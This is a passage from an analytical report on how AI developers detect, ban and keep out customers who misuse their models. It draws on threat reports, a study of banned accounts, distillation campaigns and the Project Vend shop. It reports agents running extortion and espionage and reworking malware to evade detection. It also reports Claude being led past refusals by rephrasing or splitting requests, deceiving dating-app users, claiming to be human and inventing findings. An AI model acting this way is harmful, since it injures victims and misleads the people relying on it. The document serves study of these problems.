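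Anthropic limits subscribers' usage, but an agent can work through the night, when most people have stopped chatting, so a subscriber running one could cost Anthropic far more than he paid. Hongkiat's *Anthropic Just Closed the OpenClaw Subscription Loophole* reports that people had been running agents on subscriptions for months. Anthropic's documentation eventually prohibited outside developers from offering Claude logins or subscription limits in their own products without the company's approval.

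Anthropic began enforcing the restriction on OpenClaw on 4 April 2026. InfoWorld's *Anthropic cuts OpenClaw access from Claude subscriptions, offers credits to ease transition* (2026) reports that Anthropic emailed subscribers to say that tools like OpenClaw would now draw on "extra usage", which subscribers pay for separately. Some users faced costs up to 50 times higher than before, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026). OpenClaw's creator, who had joined OpenAI in February, called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers.

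Raising the price rather than banning OpenClaw suited the problem well, because subscribers could keep using it and Anthropic stopped paying for it. An earlier attempt, in January, went less smoothly. Anthropic blocked outside tools that posed as its own coding product, Claude Code, and one of its engineers acknowledged that its abuse filters had banned some users by mistake.

Google's users describe harsher treatment. *So Can we use the Gemini Subscription for Openclaw now?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, appears beside several complaints from early 2026. A subscriber paying $250 a month described a "mass ban wave" without warning. Another person reported losing access to the Gemini API after using OpenClaw and was awaiting the result of an appeal. A thread about restoring access to Antigravity, Google's coding tool, had 146 replies. These are customers' own descriptions, and they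 don't show how many bans Google imposed or reversed. The API complaint suggests that at least one user's penalty went beyond the subscription.

The evidence is mixed on whether developers act faster when their own money is at stake than when somebody else's is. If Hongkiat is right, Anthropic tolerated the practice for months. OpenAI suspended Delphi within days over a chatbot that can't have cost it much to run. When Anthropic did act, it could, unusually, apply the rule to every subscriber on the same day, because it only had to recognise which program was sending the requests. It didn't have to judge what they were for, as it must with fraud.

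## Publishing threat reports and judging what they prove

When a developer bans an account, usually only the customer finds out. In a few cases, the developer also publishes a threat report describing misuse it found and stopped. Threat reports are the main public evidence of how people use agents to break usage policies, but the company that writes them holds nearly all of the underlying evidence.

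### What a threat report contains

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes roughly 40 operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. They include cyber attacks, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological research, weapons development and distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

Most of the groups have a code beginning with GTG, for "Generative Threat Group". A typical entry covers who Anthropic thinks was responsible, what they asked Claude to do, which requests Claude refused and what Anthropic did about it. Many entries also list indicators, which are traces such as web domains and network addresses that other companies can look for in their own systems. Anthropic gives a level of confidence for some attributions. For example, it has high confidence that two units building surveillance tools worked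 for Iranian security bodies, but low confidence that an operator recruiting informants in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security rather than part of it.

For influence operations, Anthropic and OpenAI both use the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six. Category One content stays within one community on one platform. Anthropic gave a one to a batch of fake grassroots tweets in Kenya and a four to pro-Russian scripts that a radio station in the Central African Republic broadcast daily.

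Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. Some cases also depended on tips. Investigators at All Eyes on Wagner, who track Russian influence, pointed Anthropic to the radio operation, and OpenAI alerted it to the Kenyan one.

### Cases in which agents did most of the work

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal organisations' data and threaten to publish it unless they paid. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal set the aim and gave the agent a file of preferred methods, along with a cover story about authorised security testing. Claude Code decided how to get into each network and which data to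 take. It also used the stolen financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000.

Anthropic banned the accounts, began building a classifier for this kind of activity and shared indicators with partners. It didn't say whether any victim paid or how it found the accounts. The ransom notes and instructions printed in the report are simulations, so readers can't examine the originals.

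In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had stopped an espionage campaign, GTG-1002, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations and succeeded with a few. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the agent ran commands, exploited weaknesses, stole credentials and made tactical decisions, and needed people only at a few key moments. In the 2025 announcement, Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80% to 90% of the work. People approved the important steps, such as moving from scouting a target to attacking it. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September and spent about ten days mapping it, banning accounts as it found them. It also acknowledged that Claude had sometimes exaggerated or invented findings, so the attackers had to check its work.

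The September 2026 report describes a Russian espionage group, GTG-20006. Anthropic's attribution matches public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that the US and British governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly government, military and diplomatic bodies and drone companies in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents researched targets, ran phishing campaigns and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When a security product detected the group's malware, agents reworked it until the product no longer detected it. Anthropic concludes that, "at least in theory", a capable attacker can now recover faster than defenders can block it.

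People chose this group's targets and refined the agents' instructions, but scheduled jobs renewed stolen logins and collected victims' files with nobody involved. Anthropic doesn't say when the operation began or ended.

The same report covers criminals Anthropic suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing companies' data and threatening to leak it. In one breach, they went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Another affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. The affiliate then collected login tokens for more than 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. The criminals gave the agents general goals, such as retrieving data from a set of targets, and often didn't understand the systems the agents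 were entering. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with the authorities and victims to limit the damage.

In all these cases people kept the decisions that mattered most to them, such as whom to attack and how to profit. Anthropic also warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, because people directed every step of several of the worst breaches. One Chinese-speaking group, which included two undergraduates, ran 13 agents on a schedule with nobody supervising them, but the agents mostly gathered public material, such as US military contract notices. People were more closely involved in the group's intrusions into companies, which did more obvious harm.

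### Products built on Claude

Few of the published cases involve an API customer selling a product to the public. The clearest is a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps. It advertised the apps as fully human, but about three in four profiles were Claude. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people. Users paid to keep the conversations going, and the studio hired real people for the video calls that Claude couldn't make.

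Claude stayed in character in effectively every exchange Anthropic sampled, including some in which users disclosed a serious illness. In a few of them, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning but continued. Anthropic says that the system prompt looked like an ordinary companion app's and that the deception wasn't visible from inside any conversation.

The prompt told the personas never to admit to being automated, but Anthropic's policy allows a companion app to use the same instruction if its interface tells users that they are talking to an AI. Anthropic sees the prompt and not the interface, so it would have needed other evidence to tell a deceptive operation from a permitted app.

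A ban can also come too late to stop a project. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance platform for the country's intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, which ended Claude's part in the design work. The finished platform runs on local computers with a different model, and Anthropic acknowledges the ban didn't affect it.

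### The study of 832 banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) of Anthropic looked for patterns across 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups hundreds of attackers' techniques under broad tactics, such as gaining access or stealing data. They found 13,873 matches, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

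They then scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding scores for the threat the person posed, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential harm. Risk formulas usually multiply such components, which would give a score of zero to somebody who had built working malware but had no known victim. Adding them keeps that person's score above zero. The total measures how concerning an account is and doesn't predict whether an attack would succeed.

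Writing malicious software was the most common use, at 67% of accounts. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used Claude for lateral movement, which is moving from one computer to another inside a network after breaking in. About 80% used Claude Code. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second.

The rise is hard to interpret because the researchers chose accounts that Anthropic had enough detail to analyse, which aren't a random sample of banned accounts, let alone of attackers. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase, and an invented example shows how it could explain all of it. Suppose 200 low-risk and 300 higher-risk attackers were active in each half of the year, and Anthropic caught every low-risk one both times. If it caught 100 of the higher-risk attackers in the first half and 250 in the second,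 their share of those caught would rise from 33% to 56%, although no attacker had changed what they were doing.

Searching for accounts inside a compromised system became more common and phishing less common, which is some evidence that attackers were using Claude later in their attacks. But the study also claims that the number of attackers using AI is growing, and a change in percentages can't establish that. The 80% figure needs similar care because the sample was picked for detail. Claude Code leaves a long trail of actions, so its users may have been more likely to be included.

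The study also tested the signs that security teams traditionally use to judge an attacker.

| Sign | Relationship to the risk score |
|---|---|
| Number of techniques used | Weak (r = 0.27) |
| Technical skill | Weak (r = 0.28, with skill removed from the score) |
| Chat, API or coding tool | No statistically clear difference |
| Use of Claude for lateral movement | Average score 10.5 points higher |

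The number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with risk scores (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one), so it accounts for only about 7% of the variation in those scores. A long list of techniques once suggested a skilled and well-funded team because each one took time to learn, but now a beginner can ask a model for them. According to Anthropic, the least skilled attackers in the study used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

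Guru and colleagues argue that orchestration, or how the customer's scaffold chains the steps of an attack together, will matter more. Suppose two people each have Claude scan a network, write a script and sort some files. One asks for each step separately and copies the results from one step to the next by hand. The other has built a loop that runs against 20 targets at once, with each result triggering the next step. ATT&CK records the same three techniques for both. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30.

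The evidence that orchestration distinguishes the most dangerous customers is weaker than the evidence against relying on technique counts. ATT&CK has no entry for orchestration, so the researchers couldn't compare it across the 832 accounts in the same way, and their argument rests largely on GTG-1002. The argument is still plausible, but it would be hard to act on when enforcing policies against API customers, because Anthropic can't reliably link an agent's separate API calls. The company says it is developing ways to detect multi-step autonomous activity.

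### What OpenAI, Google and Microsoft publish

OpenAI's recent reports mostly concern people typing requests into ChatGPT. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. Members of one group asked ChatGPT for comments and cartoons blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills, and the other group attacked US tariffs and technology policy. The posts drew little or no response, and OpenAI rated them Category One.

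These groups chose the themes themselves and mainly used ChatGPT to draft posts, edit images, polish work reports and write some code for managing social media accounts. OpenAI's previous report, in February, included a similar case, in which a person linked to Chinese law enforcement had tried to use ChatGPT to plan an operation against Japan's prime minister.

Later cases were more elaborate. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes accounts that promoted a supposed expert community in Israel, whose website carried copied academic work. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026) covers a Russian and an Iranian campaign. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the Russian campaign ran a research centre in Latin America, whose local staff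 apparently didn't know whom they were working for. OpenAI rated the Russian campaign Category Five, the first it had placed at that level, because it had probably led politicians in several countries to comment publicly. The Iranian campaign placed nearly 100 articles in real news outlets under seven invented bylines.

Each company decides which investigations to publish, and OpenAI chose to focus these reports on influence operations. The contrast with Anthropic's hacking cases therefore doesn't show that criminals prefer Claude for attacks and ChatGPT for propaganda. Anthropic also reported nine influence operations in September, and many of the people behind them used Claude much as the people in OpenAI's reports used ChatGPT.

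Google and Microsoft can also observe attacks through the email services they run and the security software they sell. Google published a tracker on distillation attacks in 2026. In July, Microsoft described a method of stealing data through hotel Wi-Fi, which it called CaptiveCrunch. Anthropic says GTG-20006 used this method. Microsoft's report supports Anthropic's account of the method, but it is weaker evidence of how much of the work Claude did.

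### How much outsiders can check

Anthropic's announcement about GTG-1002 drew strong scepticism. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that it included no indicators of compromise, which left other defenders with little to check or use. The security consultant Daniel Card dismissed it as marketing. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence.

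Anthropic has since partly addressed the complaint about indicators. Its September 2026 report lists domains, network addresses or app names for many of the operations. Anthropic also says it shares indicators privately with partners, so defenders may have more of them than the public does. Outsiders still can't check the biological cases, because Anthropic withheld most details about the countries, institutions, and pathogens or techniques involved. Its reason is fair, since naming working scientists might put them in danger.

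Some parts of a threat report are easier to verify than others.

| Claim | What the developer relies on | Who else could check it |
|---|---|---|
| What the model wrote or did | Its own stored traffic | Nobody, unless the developer shares it |
| What happened to a victim | Results that the attacker's software sent back | The victim and security firms |
| Who was responsible | Account data, language, habits and slips | Governments and security firms, in part |
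| How many people a campaign reached | Public posts and the operator's own figures | Social media companies and researchers |
| Whether a ban ended the activity | Later traffic that it can link to the same people | Other developers, if the group moves to them |

Operators' own claims are especially unreliable because many operators are trying to impress a client or a boss. CNA reports that the operators in the Russian case asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for. Anthropic found a Malaysian election platform whose dashboard recorded millions of views for a senior official's account, but couldn't verify the figure. Independent reporting sometimes helps. The journalism network Forbidden Stories had described a surveillance company's product three years before Anthropic banned an account that was building something very similar.

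The complaint about marketing is partly justified, since the reports often support what their publishers already want. Anthropic emphasises that it found no misuse of its strongest models apart from one distillation case. It concludes from its biological cases that developers need to verify users and retain data, which it already does. OpenAI needs data centres, and its June report links Chinese operators to some of the opposition to them. OpenAI concedes that the operators were exploiting existing public concerns and probably changed few minds.

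Anthropic's report includes several of the company's own failures, which a company writing purely for publicity would probably leave out. Claude refused to write a Chinese police report on "stability maintenance", but after the user rephrased the request, it produced guidance naming ten private citizens to target. In another case it helped with surveillance work over many sessions. An Iranian user made ten openly malicious requests and got nine refusals, but had more success after splitting the work into small, harmless-looking pieces. Outsiders could not easily have discovered these failures, so the admissions are among the more credible parts of the report.

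### What the reports leave out

Threat reports don't show how common any kind of misuse is. The 832 accounts are a tiny fraction of the millions that Anthropic banned over roughly the same period, and the company doesn't publish how many of the rest involved hacking. It came closest to a useful total in its biological section, where it searched 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Similar figures for fraud or hacking would help readers judge whether the published cases are rare exceptions.

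The reports also rarely show how long a violation went on before the developer noticed, though the dates occasionally allow a rough estimate. A former editor of the Russian outlet Sputnik Moldova used Claude in work that included spreading false claims about Moldova's president before the election of 28 September 2025. Anthropic's report covers operations that the company stopped from December onwards, so it apparently acted at least two months after the vote.

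Anthropic says it stopped another influence network "early", although the network had already published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites. The description is fair in terms of reach, since few real people read the articles, but it is less convincing for detection, because thousands of requests had already gone through. The median time from first violation to ban for each kind of misuse would be more informative.

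The most important gap in these reports for ordinary businesses is accidental violations. Nearly everyone in them set out to do something the policy forbids. The biologists come closest to an exception, because Anthropic doesn't claim that they intended harm, but they still evaded Claude's regional restrictions. None of the cases involves a legitimate company whose agent broke the rules to reach a lawful goal the company had given it.

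Unintended violations may be rare, or Anthropic may settle them with a private warning. Its Threat Intelligence team also looks for malicious people, so it could miss careless ones. Guru and colleagues designed the risk score to register an inexperienced user who creates a dangerous tool by accident, so Anthropic could publish a category for unintended violations without inventing a new way to measure them.

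### Whether the law requires an outside check

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has required large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state since January 2026, usually within 15 days. The narrow definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage from one incident, along with certain thefts of models and losses of control. If all 17 victims of the 2025 extortion campaign had paid $500,000, the ransoms would have totaled $8.5 million, far below the $1 billion threshold.

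SB 53 could still apply indirectly to how developers enforce their usage policies. Developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and may not make materially false statements about how they follow it. If a developer's framework relied on monitoring and bans to stop customers from making biological weapons, and the monitoring didn't exist, the developer could be in breach. A false claim about how quickly it removes spammers would fall outside that rule. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also focuses on severe harm and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

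The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents, such as a death, serious harm to someone's health, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An agent shutting down an ambulance service could qualify, but most fraud and fake reviews would not. In each case the developer itself reports, and none of these duties amounts to an independent audit of how it enforces its usage policy against customers.

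The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for independent audits every year, which cover how they handle illegal content and other risks. An AI developer's API doesn't fall under this requirement merely because many businesses use it.

An audit of enforcement could fill several gaps in threat reports. An auditor could review a random sample of banned accounts, without seeing the developer's conclusions, and estimate how many bans were mistakes. The auditor could also open test accounts that break agreed rules in harmless ways, such as having an agent write fake reviews for a shop that doesn't exist. The share of test accounts the developer caught, and how long it took, would be the first public measure of detection that didn't depend on the developer's own reports of its successes.

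Developers could reasonably object that an auditor would have to read some customers' private text, and that publishing a detection rate for each type of fraud would show criminals where to concentrate. Approved auditors could read the text on the developer's own premises, much as Anthropic's reviewers do now, and publish only combined results while giving regulators the detail. Developers could begin with test accounts, which would need no customer data. Some of these could imitate an apparently honest business whose agent starts to break the rules halfway through the month, the kind of customer missing from the threat reports.

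## Keeping banned customers from coming back

Even if an audit showed that a developer caught every violator, it wouldn't show whether those violators stayed away. A ban closes an account, but the person behind it can open another, buy access from an unauthorised reseller, steal a paying customer's credentials, switch to another company's model, or download a model and run it themselves. Most of the evidence about these routes comes from developers, who can see people return to their own services more easily than they can see them go elsewhere.

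### New accounts and other companies' models

In October 2024 OpenAI reported on Stop News, a covert influence operation from Russia whose websites posed as news outlets in Africa and Britain. A year later, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described banning more accounts that were producing material for the same websites. A marketing company appeared to run the operation, and it also used ChatGPT to write advertisements for unlicensed online gambling.

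The operators asked for far fewer images, so the first ban and the publicity may have had some effect. They had also started making videos with other companies' tools, which OpenAI couldn't identify. OpenAI lowered its rating of the operation's reach from Category Three to Category Two because outside researchers had found that the operation's supposed partnerships with British websites were probably fictional, not because of the ban.

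OpenAI also linked A2Z, an operation it had disrupted in 2024, to the people behind an operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025. Those people may have moved to Claude after losing access to ChatGPT, or they may already have been using both. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that such groups may use different models at different stages of their work, so losing access to one model might interrupt only part of an operation.

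Some activity can continue without a model. After OpenAI banned a network that was attacking the Philippine president online, some of the network's accounts on X kept posting.

### Stolen keys

An API key is a secret code that a customer's program sends with each call to identify its account. Anyone who copies the key can use the model as that customer, and the customer gets the bill.

Anthropic says that criminals it suspects are ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for roughly three weeks, breaking into a French retail chain and continuing an attack on a nonprofit. Separately, a French-speaking hacktivist used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. Anthropic doesn't say whether it had previously banned any of these people, so the cases show that stolen keys can provide access but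 not how often banned customers use them. It also doesn't say who cut off the key that was used for three weeks.

Banning the account is a poor response to a stolen key because the account belongs to the victim. If a thief copied the hotel software firm's key, suspending the firm would cut off all 300 hotels. Cancelling the key would stop the thief and cause the firm much less trouble, but the firm would also have to fix whatever exposed the key.

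A thief with several API keys can switch to another when one is blocked. One Russian-speaking criminal automatically switched to victims' keys after stealing them, then attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, trying to reach a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't released. Anthropic says he never reached it, and that the thefts it describes were from customers' systems, not its own.

### Resellers

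A banned customer can avoid detection by using an unauthorised reseller, because the developer sees only the reseller's accounts. The dating-app studio that used Claude for its fake profiles relied on such resellers.

However, the customer has to trust the reseller. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that advertised cheap Claude access, sent requests to a different model and stole the buyers' Anthropic credentials. Other resellers save conversations and sell them, and the Chinese AI company SenseTime bought some as training material. A fraudster who uses a reseller may therefore be giving a stranger a full record of the fraud.

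Some people use Claude without knowing it. Anthropic found that Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, had forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. One user, probably linked to the Chinese military, was analysing camera footage of a single targeted person. Anthropic could not have stopped him with an account ban, because he thought he was using Kimi and had no Anthropic account.

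### Distillation and return at scale

Companies that want to train a model on Claude's outputs need millions of answers, so they have a strong reason to keep coming back. Anthropic's September 2026 report gives the following figures for five Chinese companies. The daily averages are calculated from its totals.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed | Average per day | Fraudulent accounts reported |
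|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May–July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two pools |
| Moonshot | May–July | Over 23 million | 250,000 | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 | Not given |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 | 273 in one ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 | Over 1,500 |

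Alibaba's case is the clearest evidence of a customer returning after a ban. When Anthropic banned its first pool of accounts, Alibaba "quickly shifted" its traffic to a second pool. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is fewer than 860 a day per account, or about one every 100 seconds, a rate an ordinary coding agent could easily match.

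The press had reported smaller figures for Alibaba in June. Kundu's *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* describes a letter in which Anthropic reported to two US senators 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts between 22 April and 5 June. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, at least 122 million of the later total came in the eight weeks after 5 June, and the daily average more than tripled, from about 640,000 to at least 2.2 million. Some of the increase could be earlier traffic that Anthropic hadn't yet traced to Alibaba. Anthropic hasn't explained how the letter's 25,000 accounts relate to the two pools.

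Publicly naming the companies didn't stop them either. According to The News International's *Alibaba's 28.8m exchanges reveal China's AI extraction strategy*, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February and put DeepSeek's total at 150,000 exchanges. Anthropic's July count for DeepSeek was about 80 times higher and covered only two weeks. Some of the increase may be because Anthropic got better at finding this traffic.

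Anthropic reports how long it observed each campaign, but not how long it took to stop one. According to the June letter, Alibaba's activity began on 22 April, and the September count runs into July, so Alibaba continued for at least ten weeks despite losing its first pool.

The NSA, CISA and FBI make similar accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They name six companies and say the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. The advisory is some corroboration, but its details may be unreliable. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025.

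### Linking accounts

Banning resellers' accounts one at a time achieves little if they can open new ones, so Anthropic tries to trace groups of accounts to the organisation behind them and act against the accounts together. It may also check a customer's identity if it suspects resale or use from an unsupported country.

The US agencies suggest looking for accounts that run around the clock, new subscriptions that immediately reach their limits, and groups of accounts that behave alike. Each sign is weak evidence on its own, but 500 accounts that opened in the same week and all stopped sending requests in the same minute would be unlikely to belong to 500 separate businesses.

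Anthropic can show that linking accounts let it remove thousands at once, but not that this kept Alibaba out. Some of the accounts had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so closing a shared network can disrupt several companies. Sharing also makes it harder to tell which company sent which requests.

Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the agencies also recommend that developers quietly send suspected distillers to a weaker model or give them less detailed reasoning. A company may then waste weeks training on the poorer answers, whereas after a ban it would know at once that it needed new accounts. However, the agencies warn that distillers run quality checks to detect this.

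Giving suspected distillers poorer answers without telling them would hurt an honest customer more than a ban would. When Belo was banned, its staff knew immediately that they had lost Claude and could appeal. A hospital that a classifier mistook for a distiller might get poorer answers for months without knowing there was anything to appeal. Developers should probably use this method only when they have traced the accounts to a known distiller.

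### Sharing intelligence

The US agencies want model developers, cloud platforms and the services that route requests between models to compare what they see, because the evidence against one customer may be split between suppliers. The agencies report that distillers' systems automatically switch to another route when one supplier blocks them.

Sharing information has helped developers recognise people they already knew about. OpenAI made the A2Z connection because Anthropic had published a detailed account of its own case. In another investigation, OpenAI found a ChatGPT account registered with an email address that had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages. Anthropic gave details of the dating-app studio to other AI companies whose models the studio had used for other parts of the work, and sent information about the apps to Apple and Google.

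The published cases contain little evidence on whether sharing information about bans kept anyone from returning. A developer that refuses a new customer because of a competitor's warning has little to report, so such successes may never be published. Sharing would also spread mistakes. For example, if Anthropic had passed Belo's name to OpenAI and Google before reversing the suspension, Belo might have lost all three suppliers over one false flag. Sharing the indicators behind a ban would be safer than sharing a list of banned customers, because each company could check the indicators against its own records.

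### Suing the people who sell access

A lawsuit can reach people who never agreed to a usage policy. ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services* reports that in late July 2024 Microsoft discovered misuse of customers' keys for Azure OpenAI, its cloud service for OpenAI's models. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) dates the case to 19 December, almost five months later. A federal court in Virginia let Microsoft seize a website the defendants relied on.

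Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes how a group took keys that customers had exposed publicly, altered what the service would produce and resold access. Buyers used that access to make sexual images of celebrities, among other things. Microsoft first sued ten unidentified people. In February 2025 it named four, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing criminal referrals. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible investigations.

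Microsoft could have cancelled the stolen keys on its own, but it had to go to court to seize the website. The case also damaged trust within the group. After the court unsealed the filings, some suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another, and others posted the lawyers' personal information online.

Microsoft calls this a powerful deterrent, but it wrote that only about two months after filing the suit, too soon to know whether the members had stayed away or joined another group. A judgment may also be hard to enforce against someone in Iran. Lawsuits make most sense against sellers, because taking down one seller can cut off many buyers. They would be a slow and expensive way to stop one person from writing scam emails.

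### Models that anyone can download

Some models have published weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. No supplier can suspend a copy running on the user's own machine, and no classifier monitors it unless the user installs one. A person without the hardware can rent it or buy access from a company that hosts the model, but a hosting company may have its own rules and can close the account.

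A ban can withhold at most the difference in ability between the developer's model and the best one the customer can get elsewhere. Suppose Claude can do 90 of the 100 tasks a criminal might want, and a downloadable model can do 70 of them. The ban affects only the other 20. If next year's downloadable model can do 80, the same ban withholds only 10. The real difference depends on the job, since translating a romance scam takes much less ability than breaking into a well-defended company.

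Distillation can narrow the gap between Claude and models that anyone can download. Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and Xiaomi have all released such models. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's outputs to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, and that Claude's safeguards don't carry over to a model trained this way. So if Anthropic fails to keep out one company that distills Claude, someone it banned for fraud may later benefit from the resulting model. Nobody outside the four companies can easily tell how much of their models' ability came from Claude and how much from their own research.

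### Whether bans only move the problem

Good evidence supports the argument that bans merely displace misuse. Stop News came back, Alibaba had another pool of accounts ready, and the surveillance platform in Mali didn't need Claude once it was built. OpenAI also found no evidence that the hackers in its October 2025 report had gained abilities they couldn't have got from public sources, so they probably lost only convenience when OpenAI banned them.

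A ban can still deter people because regaining access takes time. A thief whose stolen key stops working has to find another, and someone distilling a model who loses 5,000 accounts has to replace them. The effect depends on the person's resources, so a ban would probably deter a casual spammer more than it deterred Alibaba.

Moving can also mean settling for a weaker model. Zhipu tried to extract cyber skills from Fable but gave up when Anthropic's safeguards degraded its results. It moved to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because its staff thought their safeguards were weaker. Fable's safeguards caused this displacement rather than a ban, and Zhipu could still use Claude.

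A ban can make someone easier or harder to detect. People who open new accounts or buy from resellers give more companies a chance to recognise them, as happened with A2Z. But no developer can monitor someone who switches to running a downloaded model on their own computer. If the best downloadable model is nearly good enough for the job, a ban may barely slow the person down while leaving the developer unable to see what they are doing. This is a reason to identify a group's accounts before banning the first one, provided that nobody is being harmed in the meantime.

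A legitimate business has fewer ways to return than any of these people because it is unlikely to use stolen keys or invented names, so Anthropic can probably keep it off Claude quite effectively. But the business can still sign up with another developer the same day and give its agent the same instructions.

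## Testing the rules on an agent told to maximise without limit

A business that moves its agent to another developer may not have broken any rule. Neither Anthropic's general policy nor OpenAI's has a clause on goals, so if a customer has done nothing unusual except tell an agent to get as much as it could, a reviewer has no clause to cite. Three real configurations show what the other clauses cover: a shop run by Claude, an agent that has to earn the cost of its own computing, and ChaosGPT, whose creator told it in 2023 to seek power.

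### A shop in an office

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers on Slack, the office messaging service, while people from Andon Labs filled the fridge.

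Claudius lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It also sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid and let customers talk it into discounts. Anthropic suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree. Omohundro's argument assumes that the agent plans well, which Claudius did not do.

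Some of the agent's failures had nothing to do with profit. Over 31 March and 1 April it claimed to be a person and promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic's current policy forbids using Claude to convince people that they are dealing with a human, and customers are responsible for what their agents do. An ordinary shop owner whose agent did this could therefore be in breach without having asked it to pose as a person.

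Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and a chief executive. The chief executive, another Claude agent named Seymour Cash, set targets such as $15,000 in revenue for the quarter. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, though Anthropic credits the tools and stricter procedures more than the chief executive.

Two incidents from this phase matter for the usage policy. After an employee reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius asked them to become its security officer and began negotiating pay at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. An engineer also asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour Cash proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with the two sides settling the difference between that price and the January price. If onions had cost $0.80 a pound in January, the shop would have owed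 the engineer $60. Since 1958, US law has banned onion futures, which are bets of this kind on a later price.

Other employees reading the conversations stopped both deals. Claudius also could not pay for anything, because Anthropic wanted it to check with a person before every purchase. The shop's instruction had no closing date or upper limit, but its surroundings imposed several other limits, and most businesses would have fewer of these. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven vending machines that agents were running in the offices of AI and related companies, where an unusually large share of the customers would notice an agent misbehaving.

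### A simulated year of selling drinks

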